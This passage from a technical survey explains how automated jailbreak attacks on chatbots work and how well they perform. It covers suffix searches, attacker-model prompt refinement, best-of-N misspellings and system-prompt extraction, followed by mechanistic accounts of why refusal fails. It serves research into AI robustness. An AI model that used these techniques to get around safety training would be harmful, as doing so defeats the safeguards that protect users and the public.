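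The method had more trouble with Llama 2. With GPT-4 as the judge and one training request, it succeeded on 31 per cent of the training requests and 35 per cent of the unseen ones, compared with 33 and 12 per cent for GCG. These results required a $w_2$ of 150, which raised the average perplexity to 769. The paper describes ten runs, but GCG's 33 per cent has a standard deviation of 57.7, exactly what one success in three runs would give, so the GCG baseline may rest on very little data. Optimising on several requests made the results on unseen ones worse, and Zhu and colleagues suspect a fault in their program.

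### Familiar strategies that nobody supplied

Many of the suffixes resemble handwritten jailbreak prompts, although the search had none to imitate. Some move the request into a fictional setting, another language or a piece of code, which Zhu and colleagues suggest takes the model outside the situations its safety training covered. Others add detailed instructions about format or sources, which they suggest makes following instructions compete with refusing.

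This is good evidence that such strategies themselves lower the token-forcing loss, since nobody selected them for looking like jailbreaks. But the method draws its words from the attacked model's next-token probabilities, and Vicuna was trained on conversations shared by ChatGPT users, some of which may have contained jailbreak attempts. Zhu and colleagues also print selected examples and don't count how many suffixes used a recognisable strategy.

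Because the method needs no examples, it is easy to adapt to other goals. Zhu and colleagues used it to make Vicuna-7B reveal its system prompt, using the first 16 tokens of that prompt as the target. It succeeded with 96 per cent of the prompts, while asking directly worked with 2 per cent.

### Beam search without gradients

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) kept the left-to-right order but dropped the gradient. Its method, BEAST, maintains a set of several suffixes, called a beam. At each step it samples several next tokens for every suffix from the attacked model's probabilities, scores all the extended suffixes by how likely they make the target, and keeps the best. For example, with a beam of two suffixes and two samples for each, the best two of four go on to the next step.

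The text stays fairly natural, even though the exact score contains no readability term, because every token is one the model might have written anyway. A larger beam with more samples gives the search more candidates, which raises the success rate but makes the text less natural.

BEAST also takes little compute. Cardoso and colleagues point out that the same run of the model that scores a suffix also gives the probabilities for its next token. For a 40-token suffix, BEAST computes about 8,800 scores with a beam of 15 and 15 samples each, while AutoDAN (Zhu) would need around 80,000. The attacker needs only token probabilities, but these must include the ones for continuing the user's own message, which a chat interface doesn't normally provide.

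On Vicuna-7B, using one graphics processor, BEAST succeeded on 66 per cent of requests after 10 seconds, 89 per cent after a minute and 98 per cent after 2.65 minutes. In one minute, AutoDAN (Zhu) reached 20 per cent and AutoDAN (Liu) reached 10 per cent. That comparison heavily favours BEAST, because AutoDAN (Zhu) can write only three or four tokens in a minute at the speed Zhu and colleagues report. Given more than an hour per request, it reached 70 per cent.

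Sadasivan and colleagues sampled five answers to each attack text and used a lenient test, counting the attack as a success if any answer lacked a refusal phrase. Human raters nonetheless judged 96 per cent of 50 sampled attacks on Vicuna successful. BEAST can also produce universal suffixes by summing the model's predictions and losses over several requests. Suffixes optimised on ten requests worked on 84 per cent of unseen ones.

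Llama 2 mostly resisted. BEAST succeeded on 9 per cent of requests in one minute and 12 per cent in two.

### Continuous values with a fluency term

PEZ and GBDA failed on chatbots when they searched over continuous values. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *COLD-Attack*, tried again with a technique from controllable text generation. COLD-Attack gives every vocabulary entry a score at every position of the suffix and adjusts all the scores together. It needs white-box access, because it follows the gradient of an "energy" that should be as low as possible:

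$$E = \lambda_1 E_{\text{attack}} + \lambda_2 E_{\text{fluency}} + \lambda_3 E_{\text{words}}$$

The attack term is the token-forcing loss. The fluency term is low when the scores at each position agree with a language model's predictions. After "in the blink of an", for example, it pulls the next position towards "eye". The last term keeps refusal phrases out of the suffix. The $\lambda$ values are weights.

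Each step moves the scores $\tilde{y}$ downhill and adds random noise $\epsilon$, which helps the search leave poor solutions early on:

$$\tilde{y}^{\,n+1} = \tilde{y}^{\,n} - \eta\,\nabla E(\tilde{y}^{\,n}) + \epsilon^n$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The method turns the scores into words only once, after 2,000 steps, with a language model guiding the choice of tokens. Without this guidance, the text usually isn't fluent, even with the fluency term.

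Guo, Yu and colleagues compared the methods on 50 AdvBench requests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that GPT-4 judged successful, the perplexity measured with Vicuna-7B, and the time per request on one V100, an older data-centre processor.

| Method | Vicuna-7B success | Vicuna-7B perplexity | Llama 2 success | Llama 2 perplexity | Minutes on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92 | 822 | 68 | 5,740 | 235 |
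| GCG-reg | 70 | 78 | 28 | 1,142 | 242 |
| AutoDAN (Zhu) | 84 | 33 | 68 | 152 | 353 |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | 92 | 15 | 66 | 102 | 20 |
| COLD-Attack | 86 | 33 | 66 | 25 | 15 |

Excluding GCG-reg, the success rates on Llama 2 differ by only one request. But COLD-Attack produces more fluent text there and takes a small fraction of the time that the gradient-based left-to-right and token-swapping searches take.

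These rates for GCG and AutoDAN (Zhu) on Llama 2, both 68 per cent, are about twice the 33 and 31 per cent that Zhu and colleagues reported, also with GPT-4 as the judge. A third group, whose work is described below, got 24 and 21 per cent by counting refusal phrases. The rates depend heavily on the test conditions, but the two methods perform similarly in all three papers. Making the text readable therefore seems to reduce an attacker's success very little when every request gets its own search.

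Because COLD-Attack adjusts all positions together, it isn't limited to suffixes. It can also rewrite the whole request while keeping its meaning, or fit text between the request and a later instruction. Its rewrites succeeded on 74 per cent of requests to Llama 2, as judged by GPT-4. Ordinary paraphrases by GPT-4 succeeded on 4 per cent, so rewording a request rarely works unless the wording is optimised.

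### Models trained to write suffixes

All these methods start a new search for each request. An attacker can instead train a language model on the results of many searches and have it write a suffix for any request in seconds.

Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that many of the suffixes GCG tests and rejects would have worked, and that the suffix with the lowest loss can fail. In the failures they examined, the loss was concentrated in the target's first token. The model began with a refusal, although it would have continued with the target if it had produced that first token. On 30 requests to Llama 2, trying every suffix GCG had tested raised the success rate from 20 to 77 per cent.

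Liao and Sun then trained Llama-2-7B, a model without chat training, on pairs of requests and successful suffixes. Collecting the pairs requires white-box access and a great deal of computing. They report that searches on 100 requests took 122 hours, and at that rate the 445 requests they started with would take over 500 hours. Once trained, the generator writes 200 suffixes for a new request in about four seconds and needs no access to the attacked model. The suffixes are gibberish, like the GCG suffixes it learned from.

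AmpleGCG's main result was a 99 per cent success rate on Llama 2, but a request counted as a success if any of its 200 suffixes worked. On average about 11 did, so a single suffix worked roughly one time in 18. An attacker who sends up to 200 messages for one request is also much easier to notice.

The number of attempts explains most of the gain over GCG. One universal GCG suffix succeeded on 39 per cent of the test requests, but trying all 257 universal suffixes saved during a single run succeeded on 94 per cent. About 30 of those 257 worked on a typical request, compared with 12 of 257 from AmpleGCG. AmpleGCG's suffixes were therefore individually weaker, but they were also more varied, which presumably helped with the last few requests. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a successor designed to achieve higher success rates in fewer attempts.

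Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a model, AdvPrompter, to write readable suffixes. Training alternates between two steps. First, a beam search looks for a good suffix for each training request, choosing among tokens that AdvPrompter proposes and scoring them by readability and by how probable they make the target. The second step fine-tunes AdvPrompter on these suffixes, so the next round starts from better proposals. Training needs only grey-box access to the attacked model.

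Training AdvPrompter against a seven-billion-parameter target takes about 16 hours on two A100 processors, after which it generates a new suffix in one or two seconds. In the same tests, AutoDAN (Zhu) needed about 23 minutes to attack a single request, so AdvPrompter takes less total time once there are more than about 40 requests.

The table compares it with universal suffixes from the other two methods on unseen AdvBench requests. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. The warm-started version first learned from suffixes found against Vicuna-13B.

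| Model | Method | One attempt | Ten attempts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 36.7 | 82.7 | 91,473 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN (Zhu) | 63.2 | 84.9 | 76 |
| Vicuna-7B | AdvPrompter | 33.4 | 87.5 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | GCG | 1.0 | 2.1 | 106,375 |
| Llama 2 | AutoDAN (Zhu) | 1.0 | 2.1 | 374 |
| Llama 2 | AdvPrompter | 1.0 | 7.7 | 87 |
| Llama 2 | AdvPrompter, warm-started | 12.5 | 46.1 | 159 |

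With one attempt on Vicuna, AutoDAN (Zhu) succeeded nearly twice as often as AdvPrompter. AdvPrompter caught up when given ten attempts, which took almost no extra computation, while the other methods need a new search for each attempt. On Llama 2, most of AdvPrompter's success came from the warm start. Even with it, a separate GCG search for each request succeeded about twice as often as AdvPrompter in a single attempt, at 24 per cent.

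The refusal-phrase test also counts off-topic answers as successes. Paulus and colleagues give an example in which a fluent suffix changed the meaning of the request, so the model's answer was harmless. When they used a stricter GPT-4 judge, success rates fell by 10 to 15 per cent, but the ranking of the methods did not change.

Paulus and colleagues conclude that gradients are not crucial for finding attack texts, particularly readable ones, because requiring readable text already narrows the search so much. But when Zhu and colleagues let next-token probabilities alone choose the shortlist, AutoDAN (Zhu) almost never succeeded. BEAST also chooses its candidates by next-token probabilities alone, yet it does well on Vicuna, perhaps because it keeps several suffixes and selects among them only by the probability of the target. AdvPrompter's search produced worse suffixes than AutoDAN (Zhu)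 until training improved its proposals. A gradient therefore seems to be one of several ways to find the few plausible tokens that also help the attack.

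## Searching with queries alone

An attacker without access to the model's weights can still send a prompt, examine the output and revise the prompt. If the interface returns token probabilities, the attacker can use them to guide the search. If it returns only the answer, the attacker needs another way to tell which failed attempts came close, or has to make enough attempts to succeed without that information.

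### Random search on the first token

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) combines a handwritten prompt with a very simple search. Each message contains a fixed set of rules, the request and a suffix, initially 25 tokens long. At every step, the program changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix, sends the message and reads the log-probability of "Sure" as the first token of the answer. The program keeps the change if the log-probability has risen and otherwise returns to the previous suffix.

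Suppose the riddle bot gives "Sure" a probability of 0.010. One random change lowers this to 0.008, so the program discards it. The next raises it to 0.013, so the program keeps it and continues from there. Most changes fail because the program chooses them without a gradient, but testing each one takes only one query.

Zou and colleagues avoided "Sure" as a target because a suffix can make it likely by changing the subject. Here the handwritten rules already tell the model how to continue and to stay on topic, so the suffix only has to make the first token likely. But with very long suffixes, such as those of 60 tokens, the model often began with "Sure" and then answered an unrelated request.

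Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 scored the answer ten out of ten. They allowed up to 10,000 steps and up to ten restarts. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Handwritten prompt | With random search | With random search from an earlier suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0 | 100 | 100 |
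| Gemma-7B | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | – | 96 |
| GPT-4o, adapted prompt | 72 | – | 100 |

In the last column, each search starts from a suffix that already worked on an easier request, as in I-GCG. This doubled the success rate on Llama 2 and took far fewer queries. Most requests needed fewer than 200 steps, while a full GCG run tests 256,000 candidates.

The Llama results are impressive because the models ran with a system prompt telling them to behave safely, a condition under which AutoDAN (Liu) does poorly. The handwritten prompt alone never worked on them, so the search was necessary. But the search also built on a strong prompt. The researchers had refined it rule by rule on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it succeeded every time without a suffix.

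On GPT-4o, the prompt mattered more than the search. The original prompt never worked on its own, and random search barely improved it. A rewritten prompt had a 72 per cent success rate before any search. It puts some of its rules in the system message, which ordinary chat users can't write, so it isn't strictly a fixed-input attack.

The method also depends on what the interface returns. OpenAI's interface listed only the 20 most likely tokens, but the prompt could usually get "Sure" onto that list. Noise in the log-probabilities was a bigger problem. They varied when Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same message 1,000 times, even with the random seed fixed and the temperature, the setting for randomness, at zero. Because of this noise, the program can keep a change that only seemed to help.

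Small changes to an interface can stop such attacks. Two earlier query-based methods, one by Hayase and colleagues, relied on a setting that let users shift token probabilities, and they stopped working when OpenAI changed it. Anthropic's interface returned no probabilities for Claude, so random search couldn't run on it. The researchers instead reused suffixes found on GPT-4, or used a feature of the interface to write the beginning of Claude's answer. Writing part of the answer is a different kind of attack, because it controls more than the user's message.

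### Evolving a suffix from the text of the answers

*Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) describes a search that doesn't use the model's output probabilities. Its genetic algorithm starts from random tokens, then recombines and mutates whole suffixes. Much as ForgeDAN later did, it scores each suffix by how similar the model's answer is to a target, here the opening "Sure, here is a".

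Lapid and colleagues wanted universal suffixes, so they averaged each suffix's score over 50 training requests. Each search ran for 100 generations of 10 to 30 suffixes, which took 50,000 to 150,000 queries. They counted an attack as successful if the answer began with the exact target and contained no refusal phrase. On unseen AdvBench requests, the suffixes succeeded about 95 per cent of the time on Vicuna-7B and 98 per cent on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

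These figures are hard to interpret. Nearly every other comparison finds Llama 2 much more resistant than Vicuna, but here it was the easier target even without a suffix, with a success rate of 16 per cent compared with 0.6 per cent for Vicuna. The researchers had also told the models to open with the target phrase if they knew the answer, so the test may partly measure how well a model follows formatting instructions.

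The search was also surprisingly short, since ten suffixes per generation over 100 generations gives at most 1,000 different suffixes. If so few are enough, many random strings might have worked just as well, and testing some would have been a useful control.

*GAS-Leak-LLM* uses a similar algorithm and reports far lower rates. Each generation tests ten suffixes on 20 requests each, so 100 generations take about 20,000 queries. A refusal scores −1. Any other answer's score is its similarity to a compliant target minus its similarity to a standard refusal, and a score of at least 0.6 counts as a jailbreak.

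On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the success rate rose from 6 per cent without a suffix to 18 per cent with one evolved on the same model. In a separate comparison, suffixes of readable sentences reached 20 per cent and suffixes of random tokens reached 12 per cent. The other target, Qwen2.5-3B, complied with 93 per cent of the requests without a suffix and slightly fewer with one.

The scoring rule may have contributed to the weak results on Llama. All refusals get the same score, so the scores don't show which failed suffix came closest to working. At the starting rate of 6 per cent, a test on 20 requests would produce only about one jailbreak, leaving very little basis for choosing between suffixes.

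### A language model that proposes prompts

A refusal often contains information that a similarity score doesn't capture. If the riddle bot explains that it can't discuss clocks, a person would use that explanation to reword the request. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) assigns the rewording to a second language model. In its method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attacking model writes a complete prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacking model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, assesses what went wrong and writes a new prompt.

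The attacking model receives the whole history, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. The successful prompt is therefore a fixed input, although a dialogue between two models produced it.

Chao and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker. They ran 30 streams of up to three prompts, so each request took at most 90 queries. They chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, as the judge because it rarely labels a harmless answer as a jailbreak. The table gives the results on 100 requests.

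| Target | Success rate, per cent | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88 | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4 | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3 | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0 | – |

In the same tests, GCG succeeded on 56 per cent of requests to Vicuna and 2 per cent of those to Llama 2. PAIR needs far fewer queries than GCG, though the "twenty" in the paper's title is a little low. The average is below 20 only for Vicuna and for the three successes on Claude Instant.

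The averages also leave out failed attacks, which use all 90 queries. On GPT-4, the 48 successes took about 1,140 queries in total and the 52 failures took 4,680. Counting both, the attack needed roughly 121 queries per success, which is still very few.

It is less clear how much the feedback helps. With three prompts per stream, the attacking model gets only two chances to respond to a refusal. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard version with 90 first attempts that used no feedback, with GPT-3.5 as the target and the same attacker and judge as before. The standard version succeeded on 98.8 per cent of requests and the version without feedback on 92.7 per cent, which match 81 and 76 successes out of 82 requests. Individual prompts worked 7.2 per cent of the time in the standard version and 6.5 per cent without feedback.

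Most of PAIR's success on this target therefore seems to come from asking a capable model for many different prompts. Feedback could matter more on a target where nearly every first attempt fails.

*Tree of Attacks* (2023) introduces TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which extends PAIR with branching and pruning. The attacking model writes several revisions of each prompt, and an evaluator model discards the weaker ones. The branching factor $b$ is the number of revisions per prompt, the width $w$ is the maximum number of prompts kept after each round, and the depth $d$ is the number of rounds. PAIR is the special case with $b = 1$ and no pruning.

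With a branching factor of two and a width of four, for example, four prompts become eight and the evaluator keeps four. Without pruning, one prompt would have 1,024 descendants after ten rounds. Pruning limits each round to $w \times b$ new prompts, so a search of $d$ rounds produces at most $w \times b \times d$. In the paper's tests, branching raised the success rate and pruning reduced the number of queries.

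TAP's advantage over PAIR varies with the target. Andriushchenko and colleagues list *HarmBench* results for both methods, judged by a smaller model trained on GPT-4's verdicts. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP's success rate was 36 per cent and PAIR's was 33. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, TAP's was 14 per cent and PAIR's was 15. TAP had a clear lead only on R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, with 61 per cent compared with PAIR's 48.

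### Remembering what worked

PAIR and TAP start from scratch with every request. *AutoDAN-Turbo* describes a system that keeps a library of strategies, general descriptions of how to phrase a request. A separate model scores the target's answers, so the attacker needs only the target's text output. When a strategy raises the score, the system stores it. On a later attempt, the system uses the target's last answer to look up strategies that may help, and the attacking model writes a prompt based on them.

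Like AutoDAN (Liu), AutoDAN-Turbo produces readable prompts, uses a language model to write new wordings and reuses whatever has scored well. But it reuses ideas across requests, while AutoDAN (Liu) reuses sentences and words only within the search for one request. AutoDAN-Turbo also has no genetic algorithm and doesn't need the token probabilities that AutoDAN (Liu) uses for its score, so it can attack models that don't reveal them.

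*AutoDAN-Reasoning* starts with the strategy library that AutoDAN-Turbo built and uses more queries on each request. One version, best-of-N, generates several prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. The other uses beam search to combine strategies. It tests a few strategies separately, then adds a second strategy to each and keeps the best pairs. It continues this way up to a set limit.

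Suppose the system retrieves ten strategies, keeps two combinations at a time and combines up to three strategies. It tests two single strategies, then 18 pairs (nine for each single strategy) and then 16 triples, or 36 prompts in all. Testing every combination of up to three strategies would take 175 prompts. But beam search can miss two strategies that work only together, because it never tests the pair unless one of them is already in the beam.

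### Thousands of misspelt requests

Best-of-N jailbreaking uses no learning. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent randomly altered copies of a request, with scrambled letters, changed capitals and altered characters, until one succeeded or 10,000 had failed.

The test used 159 requests from HarmBench and eight models or defended systems. GPT-4o judged the answers, and people checked every answer it flagged. An incomplete answer could count as a success if it gave the user relevant information. After 10,000 attempts per request, the success rate was 89 per cent on GPT-4o, 78 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single plain request succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini. These models are from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

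Many attacks needed far fewer attempts. After only 100, the rate was already 50 per cent on GPT-4o and 41 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hughes and colleagues describe the slowing improvement with a power law, where $N$ is the number of attempts and ASR is the attack success rate:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

The left side is zero when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls. When most requests succeed, it roughly equals the share that fail. The constant $a$ sets the starting level, and $b$ sets how quickly extra attempts raise the success rate. Across many models, $b$ was similar, while $a$ varied a lot.

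The two published rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41 per cent at 100 attempts and 78 per cent at 10,000, give rough constants of $a \approx 3.2$ and $b \approx 0.28$. With these values, ten times as many attempts cut $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ roughly in half. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives $a \approx 4.1$ and $b \approx 0.39$. Each of these estimates uses only two points, whereas Hughes and colleagues fitted their curves to whole runs.

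At 500 attempts, the curves predict 57 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69 per cent for GPT-4o. The paper's text gives 68 per cent for Claude and 56 per cent for GPT-4o, so the two figures are probably swapped there.

Success improves much more slowly under a power law than it would if every attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding. If that chance were 1 per cent, 37 per cent of requests would still be unsolved after 100 attempts and almost none after 1,000. Improvement is slower in practice because some requests are harder than others. The easy ones succeed early, so the remaining attempts go to increasingly hard ones.

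A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate on text requests after 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the attack might eventually succeed on any request, though they say this needs testing with many more attempts.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the success rate doesn't follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that improvement becomes exponential at very large $N$, but the paper argues that this may only reflect the limited size of the test sets. This is plausible because, in a set of 159 requests, a few hard ones eventually make up all the failures, and the curve then depends on each one's chance of success. The formula is therefore a useful summary over the tested range, but weak evidence about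 the success rate after a million attempts.

With 500 attempts each, randomly altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as plain ones on the three models that Hughes and colleagues highlight. Resending the plain request at temperature zero hardly helped, because the model then gives nearly the same answer every time. More generally, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the attempts are genuinely different, and recommends checking what fraction of the answers are distinct.

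A text often succeeds partly by luck. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful texts again, only about 20 per cent of the answers were harmful. Such a text, if published, is therefore much less dependable for other attackers than a good universal suffix.

### Natural additions from a small model

Beetham and colleagues kept the repeated sampling but replaced the misspellings with fluent text. Their method, LIAR (Leveraging Inference-time Alignment to jailbReak), gives the request to GPT-2, which continues it for up to 30 tokens. The attacker sends the request and continuation together to the target model, then repeats with new continuations. GPT-2 needs no further training.

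In tests of LIAR on 104 AdvBench requests, an attack counted as successful if at least one answer had no refusal phrase in its first 30 or so tokens. On Vicuna-7B, LIAR succeeded on 13 per cent of requests with one attempt, 53 per cent with ten and 97 per cent with 100. Sending each request 100 times without LIAR's additions succeeded on only 7 per cent. With 100 attempts on newer models, LIAR succeeded on 96 per cent of requests to Llama 3.3 70B and 37 per cent of those to GPT-4.1.

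The variety of the continuations mattered more than the ability of the model writing them. When the chat version of Llama 2 wrote the continuations for Vicuna, 33 per cent of first attempts worked, far more than with GPT-2. But after 100 attempts the success rate was only 41 per cent, presumably because the continuations were too similar.

As with AdvPrompter, some of the answers counted as successes are off-topic. In one of the paper's examples, the model only finished the sentence that GPT-2 had begun. Longer continuations make off-topic answers more likely.

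Beetham and colleagues describe LIAR as 10 to 100 times faster than earlier suffix attacks. Their timings exclude the time spent generating the target's answers, which on Vicuna took about six times as long to produce as the continuations. Even with the answers included, 100 attempts would take less than half a minute, compared with about 15 minutes for one GCG suffix. But LIAR, like AmpleGCG, needs to send the target many messages.

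The paper also proves that LIAR approaches an optimal attack as the number of attempts grows. The proof measures optimality by how highly the chosen continuation ranks among everything GPT-2 might write, and the best of many random samples will rank near the top. GPT-2 may still be unlikely to write a continuation that works. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, LIAR succeeded on 9 per cent of requests with 1,000 attempts at each, while GCG succeeded on 24 per cent with a single optimised suffix for each.

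## Why the attack texts work and when they transfer

The searches described so far can find attack texts without an explanation of why they work. Researchers have looked for one in how developers train chatbots, how the answers are worded and what the model computes before it answers. Their results also help explain why a text found on one model works on only some other models.

### Gaps in safety training

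Developers train a chatbot to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) calls this competing objectives. In one example, prefix injection, the user tells the model to begin its answer with a particular cheerful phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to follow it. After that opening, a refusal is unlikely. In another example, refusal suppression, the user tells the model not to use the words it would normally refuse with.

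The second cause Wei and colleagues propose is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a huge and varied body of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples. It can therefore understand requests in forms its safety training never covered. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) gives the example of Base64, a standard code for writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A model may have seen enough Base64 to read a request written in it, but have learned to refuse only requests in ordinary language.

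These explanations fit many attacks, but they may be too broad, because both can fit the same one. GCG's gibberish suffixes are unlike anything in a safety training set, which suggests mismatched generalisation. But one of them also contained a rough instruction to open with "Sure", which suggests competing objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) aims to test mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually. If the combination works, the cause could still be either one, because the combined prompt also contains more instructions that compete with refusing. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a "prominent hypothesis".

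Plain prefix injection is also a weak attack. When Zou and colleagues asked models to start with "Sure, here's", the success rate rose only from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0 to 13.1 per cent on GPT-4. It stayed at zero on two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2. If competing objectives explain why GCG works, its suffixes must do much more than add this instruction.

Better evidence comes from changing the training. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on answers written by the chat version. Across five sets of unsafe requests, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 0.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.0 per cent for the chat version. But GCG found working suffixes for the fine-tuned model within the first few steps, while the chat version was much harder and slower to attack.

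So a model can learn to refuse ordinary requests without learning to withstand attacks, as mismatched generalisation predicts. The experiment does not show which part of the original training made the difference, because the chat version had both more safety training and a different kind.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) offers a more specific account. It calls safety training shallow if it changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the answer. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model's predictions $p$ and the original model's predictions $q$ at each position:

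$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary, and the result is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose the riddle bot can open only with a refusal or with "Here's", and safety training has raised the probability of a refusal from 0.1 to 0.9. The divergence is then 1.76. A few words into a riddle, the original model gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained model gives them 0.55 and 0.45, so the divergence is only 0.005.

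Qi and colleagues found that the divergence in real chatbots was concentrated at the first positions. This describes what training changed, but they also tested the effect of the opening words directly by making refusal openings more likely in a model without safety training. The model became about as safe as a trained one. The first few words can therefore determine whether the rest of the answer is safe, which is why an attack that aims only for a compliant opening can work.

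The first token is also hard for GCG to optimize. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss of each target token during attacks on Llama 2. After 100 steps, the loss on the first token was still above 10, meaning a probability below 1 in 22,000. A search that targeted only this token brought its loss almost to zero in the same number of steps.

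However, the suffixes from that shorter search rarely jailbroke the model until a further search optimized them for the whole target string, so a compliant first word evidently isn't enough.

Safety training doesn't have to be concentrated at the start of the output. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before it responds. The divergence then spreads across the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades afterwards.

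### A direction for refusal

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusal depends on one direction in the space of these states. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sets out the calculation. Take a set $\mathcal{R}$ of prompts that the model refuses and a set $\mathcal{N}$ that it answers, and subtract the average hidden state of the second from that of the first:

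$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{R}}h(x) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{N}}h(x)$$

Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat{r}$. A researcher can then add this direction to a hidden state or remove it:

$$h_{\text{added}} = h + \alpha\hat{r}, \qquad h_{\text{removed}} = h - (\hat{r}^{\top}h)\,\hat{r}$$

In two dimensions, if $h$ is (3, 4) and $\hat{r}$ is (1, 0), removing the direction gives (0, 4), and adding it with $\alpha = 2$ gives (5, 4). In a real model, adding the direction makes the model refuse prompts it would otherwise answer, and removing the direction makes the model answer prompts it would otherwise refuse. This is causal evidence, because the prompt stays the same and only the hidden state changes. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* used the same two operations to check the direction in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

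Arditi and colleagues then studied how an adversarial suffix affects this direction. They looked at attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens and add it to the hidden state, and picked the eight that added most to the refusal direction when the model read harmful requests. With an adversarial suffix, these heads added far less to that direction than with no suffix or a random one.

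This part of the evidence is correlational. The suffix lowers the refusal signal and makes the model comply, but it could cause compliance in some other way. The lowered signal is probably the cause, since the removal experiment showed that lowering it is enough to produce compliance. A stricter test would restore the signal with the suffix still in place and check whether the model refuses again.

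*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different tool, sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into many separate features. Suffix tokens suppressed the features associated with refusal, some much more than others. Holding the features that represent harm at a fixed value also suppressed refusal. This had less effect where the suffix had already suppressed refusal more, which suggests that the two interventions work partly in the same way. The researchers used suffixes from an existing collection because GCG failed on both models they studied.

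GCG worked better when Lin and colleagues made it target hidden states, which also suggests that suffixes succeed by changing how the model represents the request. However, the objective Lin and colleagues used didn't include the refusal direction.

### What the model reads before it answers

Attention heads give every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix shifts the weights of the important heads from the request to the suffix. This weakens the refusal signal even though the request is still in the prompt. For example, if the request tokens would contribute 5 units to the refusal direction at full weight and all other tokens would contribute nothing, cutting the request's weight from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces the contribution from 3 units to 1.

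*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov et al., 2025) traces the effect of GCG's suffixes to the last few tokens before the answer, which belong to the chat template. At these positions, the suffix has unusually large influence and the request has unusually little. This pattern is stronger for suffixes that work on more requests.

That relationship could be a side effect of whatever makes a suffix universal, so Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether changing attention capture changes how well the attack works. Suffixes optimised on a single request worked on more of the other requests when the search rewarded attention capture. Suppressing attention capture inside the model made GCG's attacks less effective, with little harm to ordinary use. These results are the best evidence that attention capture causes the jailbreak, but they concern GCG's suffixes, and a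 long readable prompt may work differently.

The measured drop in attention to the request occurs at the positions just before the answer, where the model determines how the answer opens. The model can still answer the request, presumably because later tokens can draw on it, and the target string repeats it.

Together, these findings suggest that the GCG suffix draws attention away from the request, so the attention heads add less to the refusal direction and a compliant opening becomes more likely. If safety training is shallow, little then stops the model from continuing.

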